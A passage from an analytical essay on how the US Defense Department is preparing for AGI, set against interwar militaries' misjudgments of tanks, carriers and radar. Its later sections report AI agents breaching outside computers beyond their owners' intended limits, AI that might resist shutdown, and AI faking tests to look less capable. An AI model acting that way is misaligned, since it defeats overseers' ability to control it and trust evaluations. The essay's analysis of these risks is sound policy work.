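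The officials who would judge AGI are also responsible for speeding up AI. The deputy secretary, who co-chairs the committee, receives monthly reports on the AI projects' pace. Michael is a member of the committee, supervises the AI office and has to set up the Barrier Removal Board. This may make coordination easier. But anyone warning that the department was moving too fast would have to persuade the people whose job is to make it move faster. The R101 made its fatal flight partly because nobody at the Air Ministry was in a position to say no.

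Michael also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The announcement did not specify what authority the force would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

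The task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science council on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last category may come closest to AGI. The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the steering committee's report is due, so the government could have two official views on advanced AI by the end of that winter.

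The evidence on ownership is therefore mixed. The question was given to senior people with a deadline, which suggests caution, but they have no full-time staff, budget or independence from the adoption campaign, which suggests neglect.

### Engineers and commanders

Technical staff and users are working closely together on current tools. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a GenAI.mil task force has been improving the workflows of units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. The CDAO, as the AI office was then called, started its battle-management project with Indo-Pacific Command and planned to field the first targeting agents within a year. The strategy also requires every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an officer or official to develop AI tools together with ways of fighting.

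Commanders may lose some control during the rollout. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see it as a change in who has authority to make decisions. This is a reason to have engineers nearby, since a commander who relies on a system's advice needs someone who can explain when it tends to be wrong.

Private companies have much of the expertise on the most advanced models. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for classified work such as planning operations and selecting targets. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute with the department, according to Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*. The steering committee may bring in people from outside the government, but section 1535 does not require this, and all the posts the section names belong to officials.

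Officers who use current models daily learn what those models get wrong. They could also come to judge AGI by this year's tools, as British admirals judged carriers by the poor aircraft they had. Close contact between engineers and users is a good sign for adoption, but by itself is only weak evidence of sound judgment about AGI.

### What the department keeps

The strategy tells the armed forces to "put aside legacy approaches to combat" and to redesign their methods as if current AI had existed when they first created them. It also says that decisions about which "associated capabilities" to drop will be based mainly on measures of use and mission impact. The phrase could refer to AI tools that nobody uses, which would be sensible to drop, or to older methods that AI seems to replace. Dropping those methods would be riskier, as British infantry who relied on tanks found in 1942.

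There is little sign so far that the United States is giving up proven forces to pay for AI. Congress has also protected an older capability that advanced AI could make more valuable, certain cyber red teams that attack the department's own networks to find weaknesses. According to Legis1, Section 1507 of the defense act stops the department from abolishing these teams unless it first certifies the change to Congress. The steering committee must study how people could override an AI system. The strategy requires designs with interchangeable components, so a unit could remove a bad model without losing everything connected to it.

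Together, these hedges favor caution. They would work better if units regularly practiced with the AI switched off, but the funding review discourages this.

### A race against whom

American officials often describe military AI as a race. Népszava reports that Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, has called it a race the United States must not lose. According to CNN, the president puts outpacing China ahead of public concerns about AI. Yet the unclassified strategy never names China. It asserts that the American military has a lead but doesn't estimate its size or explain how anyone would notice it shrinking.

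The larger the department's lead, the more time it has for testing. If a rival is a few months behind and close to a decisive system, skipping some trials might be worth the risk. If the rival is years behind, or is also buying mostly ordinary tools, the department would gain very little by taking that risk. Interwar intelligence services both overestimated and underestimated rivals, so assuming a narrow lead without evidence is no safer than assuming a wide one.

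Section 1535 requires the committee to assess where adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine are heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and to develop defenses against it. This is more than American attachés in Tokyo were asked to do in the 1930s, and it is the clearest sign of sound caution in the law. The committee's findings may end up in a classified annex.

The department will also need direct experience of foreign systems. Section 1532 bans it from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and names the Chinese company DeepSeek. It allows waivers for research and national security work. The ban is reasonable for everyday use, since such software could leak data, but analysts who don't get waivers will have to judge Chinese models largely from other people's reports.

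## Where the comparison with AGI holds and where it fails

People who bring up the battleship admirals in debates about AGI usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Armed forces have misjudged transformative technologies before.
2. AGI is a transformative technology.
3. The organizational habits behind the earlier misjudgments still exist.
4. Official skepticism about AGI is therefore probably a mistake.

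The same history also supports the opposite argument, that official skepticism about AGI is probably sound. Many celebrated technologies failed, officers who held back from adopting new technology were often right, and the companies building AGI benefit from promoting it.

### What the history would have to show

The first argument depends almost entirely on the claim that AGI is transformative. If that claim is true, anyone who doubts it is wrong, whatever admirals thought in 1925. History becomes relevant if the claim is only possibly true, but the argument then needs historical evidence of something specific about doubters.

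Suppose that, before considering defense ministries' views, we put the chance that AGI will transform war within twenty years at 30 percent. If ministries doubt half of the technologies that work and half of those that fail, their doubt isn't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 30 percent. If they doubt half of the successes and three-quarters of the failures, their doubt lowers the chance to about 22 percent. It raises the chance above 50 percent only if they are more than twice as likely to doubt a technology that works as one that fails. The interwar cases can't establish this, because historians mostly chose technologies that worked. The opposite argument, that ministries' doubt is a reason to expect failure, requires ministries to be good at spotting failures. A list of failures such as airships and tankettes can't establish that either, since armed forces bought both.

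Armed forces did misjudge new technologies, but sometimes by believing in them too much, as the British army did with tanks. This is a reason to distrust any confident official judgment about AGI, including an enthusiastic one. Britain had time to correct its tank doctrine largely because of the Channel, so the contrast with France, which fell in six weeks, is weak evidence for a defender of the comparison who argues that being late is worse than being early.

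The claim about organizational habits is also only partly right. Armed forces still promote people who are good at the existing way of fighting. However, the Pentagon asked for the standard study of interwar innovation, and officers now grow up hearing about generals who failed to see the tank's importance. Schousboe (2019), in *The Pitfalls of Writing About Revolutionary Defense Technology*, quotes American official statements from 1987, 1990, 1997 and 2018 that describe the world, in nearly the same words, as unusually complex or fast-changing. She calls this presentism, the habit of seeing one's own time as uniquely turbulent. Officers today may worry more about seeming backward than about seeming gullible. Her evidence is about official language, though, and an organization can praise innovation while it keeps buying the same equipment.

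A defender of the original argument can also settle for a weaker conclusion, that a ministry should plan for AGI even if it doubts that AGI is coming. Mitre (2025) reasons this way in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Senate testimony based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at the research organization RAND. He calls AGI plausible and its pace uncertain, and asks what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. The conclusion seems right, but the reason is the size of the stakes, which would justify planning even if militaries had never misjudged the tank.

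### Five problems, and which ones have a precedent

The table sets Mitre's five problems beside their nearest interwar parallels.

| Problem | What AGI might do | Nearest interwar parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give one country a sudden, decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that prevents retaliation | Carrier strikes on fleets in harbor, though none decided the war |
| Systemic shifts | Change basic contests, such as hiding against finding | Radar and carriers |
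| Empowered nonexperts | Teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons | None |
| Artificial entities | Act on its own, and perhaps resist being switched off | None |
| Instability | Frighten rivals into arming or striking first | Fear of German bombers in 1938, though it made Britain give way |

The interwar record is most useful for understanding how AGI might cause systemic shifts in power. Citing Horowitz, Mitre says that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first, and Britain's early lead in carriers, which it later lost, supports this. The record offers almost no guidance on whether AGI could help amateurs build dangerous weapons, because owning a tank did not help anyone build another.

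### Electricity as a closer comparison

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) argues that AI resembles electricity more than a tank or a carrier. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits when people redesign other things around it. A factory gained little by replacing its steam engine with one electric motor, and much more by giving each machine its own motor.

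They expect such a technology to improve many military activities and increase industrial capacity, but to take decades to do either. Factories had dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Radar became important about fifty years after Heinrich Hertz's experiments with radio waves in 1888. If AI takes as long, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

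Ding and Dafoe also expect the benefits to go to countries with broad civilian expertise. Before the First World War, Russia's submarines were close to British standards. Ding and Dafoe use this to show that Russia was not simply bad at adopting new weapons. But its army was badly short of telephones and radio skills, and in 1914 the Germans intercepted its marching orders by radio and destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg. Horowitz has suggested that civilian development could instead spread AI quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces.

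If AI is like electricity, which has many uses, each interwar case is a better guide to a single use of AI, such as a system that selects targets, than to AGI.

Electricity complicates both arguments about skeptics. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would have replaced guns. Readers who dismissed this were right, but electricity still changed war, largely through communications. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and one of electricity's strongest promoters, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". So an official could correctly reject every silly prediction and still badly underrate the technology.

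Unlike electricity, an AI system that could do most research might invent what its own adoption requires and so shorten the delay. Ding and Dafoe partly allow for this. They note that autonomy sets some AI systems apart, that one historical case is limited evidence, and that adoption may be getting faster in general. But some of the delay was not technical. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because captains disliked receiving orders from people on land, and better radios would hardly have changed that.

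### Private builders and a missing definition

Private companies built many interwar weapons, but armed forces usually wrote the requirements and were the main customers. AI companies have a huge civilian market and mostly decide for themselves what to build. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) fears that democratic governments will be too slow to control these companies.

This was also true of electricity. Fiske complained in 1896 that American investment in electrical companies and teaching was many times what the Navy had spent on all its ships, and that sailors who became good electricians left for civilian jobs. The first British radar test relied on a BBC transmitter. A ministry can therefore cope with a technology that it doesn't control, although it depends more on outsiders. It also has to discount what they say, because the people who know most about AGI profit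 from predictions about it. (Billy Mitchell had an interest in his predictions as well, since he wanted a separate air force.)

The lack of an agreed definition is harder to deal with. An officer in 1919 could climb into a tank and see what was wrong with it, but writers on AGI don't agree on what it is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each give their own definition, and Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. Even writers who agree that AGI is close mean different things by it. Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, defines AGI in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026) as a model that matches or beats people at every cognitive task, and superintelligence as a further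 step.

The US Navy planned for carriers, and the RAF for radar, before they had the machines. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) suggested planning for AI in a similar way, by asking whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes. This is more useful than waiting for everyone to agree on a definition of AGI. But one flight past a receiver showed that radar might work, and nobody can run such a quick test to find out whether AGI is possible.

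### Estimates that expire within months

An estimate of carrier dive bombers' range stayed roughly right for most of the 1930s, but estimates of what AI can do become outdated much sooner.

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The task length doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but every 89 days if the series starts in 2024, and several later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. A year-old estimate would be too low by a factor of about three if the doubling time is seven months, or eight if it is four months.

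These figures are open to dispute. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent results by up to 20 percent. Lacey's statement that Anthropic's models write 80 percent of their own code relies on the company's own figure, and writing code is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

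Forecasts of AGI differ even more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute thinks its median expert is probably underestimating progress. Lacey expects AGI by 2035.

Faster progress weakens any comparison that depends on timing, such as how long a service could safely wait. But armed forces still need years to train and promote specialists, so the gap between what a system can do and what its users understand may become wider than it was for tanks.

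### Weapons that exceed their orders

A tank can break down, but it can't choose its own targets. Zweibelson makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which do only what people designed them to do, whereas AGI might act against its operators.

In March 2025, Mitre raised the possibility of an AI that could "break out of the box." In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' computers during security tests (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026; Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so its staff share the blame, and none of the agents was AGI. Still, the agents went beyond the limits their owners intended, which no interwar weapon could do.

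Armies have experience with subordinates who exceed their orders, such as Guderian in 1940, so an AI agent may have more in common with an officer than with a weapon. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025) likens AI to the combustion engine but adds that it may become "an actor in warfighting". The comparison with officers is limited because an army watches its officers for years before giving them a corps, and an officer with bad judgment can't be copied thousands of times, as an AI agent could be.

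This difference also weakens the interwar lesson about testing, because an AI, unlike a tank, might do badly on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Zweibelson quotes, warn that nobody knows when an AI will have a reason to fake a test and look less capable than it is. Trials like those at Biggin Hill would then show only the minimum the system can do, and a ministry might mistake that for its full ability.

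### The price of falling behind

France had no other defense once its army was beaten in 1940, but a country with nuclear weapons would still have those. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not make it safe to invade such a country, because an attacker would need to destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons at once, with a plan nobody could test, while the defender can hide weapons and build decoys. If he is right, being late with AGI would harm a nuclear power less than being late with combined arms harmed France.

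Zweibelson disagrees with Fearon and thinks the first country to reach AGI might gain an advantage that no weapon could deter. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, observes that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of a rival's AGI could lead to an attack. The British experience with German bombers supports Mueller, at least on how strongly an exaggerated threat can influence a government. It doesn't show whether Fearon or Zweibelson is right, because that depends on what AGI could do.

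### Writers who draw opposite conclusions

Lacey argues that AI will control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that a country that insists on human control will lose. He gets his date of 2035 by doubling the longest forecast from the heads of AI companies, so it is less cautious than it sounds. He also places 2035 within the Pentagon's next five-year budget cycle, although it was nine years away when he wrote.

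Lacey compares his scenario to the work of Jan Bloch, who predicted trench warfare around 1900. Soldiers dismissed Bloch as a fantasist, but he was right. They would have dismissed *Technical World*'s electric waves just as readily, so their scorn is little evidence for or against a prediction. Lacey adds that "warfighting-specific AGI" is inevitable even if AGI is delayed, but by his own definition a system built only for war would not be AGI.

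He also concedes that AGI may prove brittle in situations outside its training data, so he wants to keep well-trained conventional forces. This is sensible, and close to what navies did when they kept battleships while carriers developed. But this concession undercuts his claim about human control, because somebody has to notice that the system is failing and take over.

Zweibelson expects AGI within a decade and thinks it will make existing theories of war obsolete. He imagines interwar Germany suddenly jumping a century ahead in technology and invading Poland with stealth bombers. The interwar record suggests the bombers would have been of little use without trained crews and mechanics, which the Soviet tank force lacked in 1941. Zweibelson could answer that AGI would supply the expertise along with the machines. But if AGI breaks with all earlier experience, the mistakes of interwar generals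 don't support his view either.

Schousboe would probably find both essays familiar, although she wrote before current AI models and does not discuss AGI. She complains that writers on defense neglect "boring" improvements, and that the US Army spent years chasing technological leaps such as the "disastrous" Future Combat Systems. Her warning is useful against loose talk of revolutions, but it offers no way to identify a real one. A British official who said in 1935 that air warfare was changing unusually fast would have been right, even though he would have sounded like everyone she quotes.

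### The inferences that survive

The interwar record is more useful for its lessons about process than for forecasting AGI, because ministries still consist of people with careers, budgets and rivals, whatever the technology. It provides no basis for estimating how likely AGI is or when it will arrive, or for judging the people who doubt it.

The distinction between buying a technology and integrating it holds up against every objection, and the example of electricity strengthens it. It still makes sense for a ministry to write down what would change its mind, but AI develops so quickly that the ministry would need to check every few months. Keeping older capabilities until the new one works matters more if the new one may act beyond its instructions. Testing is still useful, but less so, because a good result in a trial no longer guarantees the same behavior in use, and a bad result may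 also be misleading.

It is much less clear whether a country can safely let others go first, as the United States did with tanks. It probably can if Ding and Dafoe are right about long delays, but probably not if AGI improves itself within days, as Lacey expects.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, such as making the systems that support AI more resilient. The lessons about process that carry over from the interwar period would also help whatever course AGI takes, so a ministry that expects no AGI before 2050 could follow them without changing its forecast.
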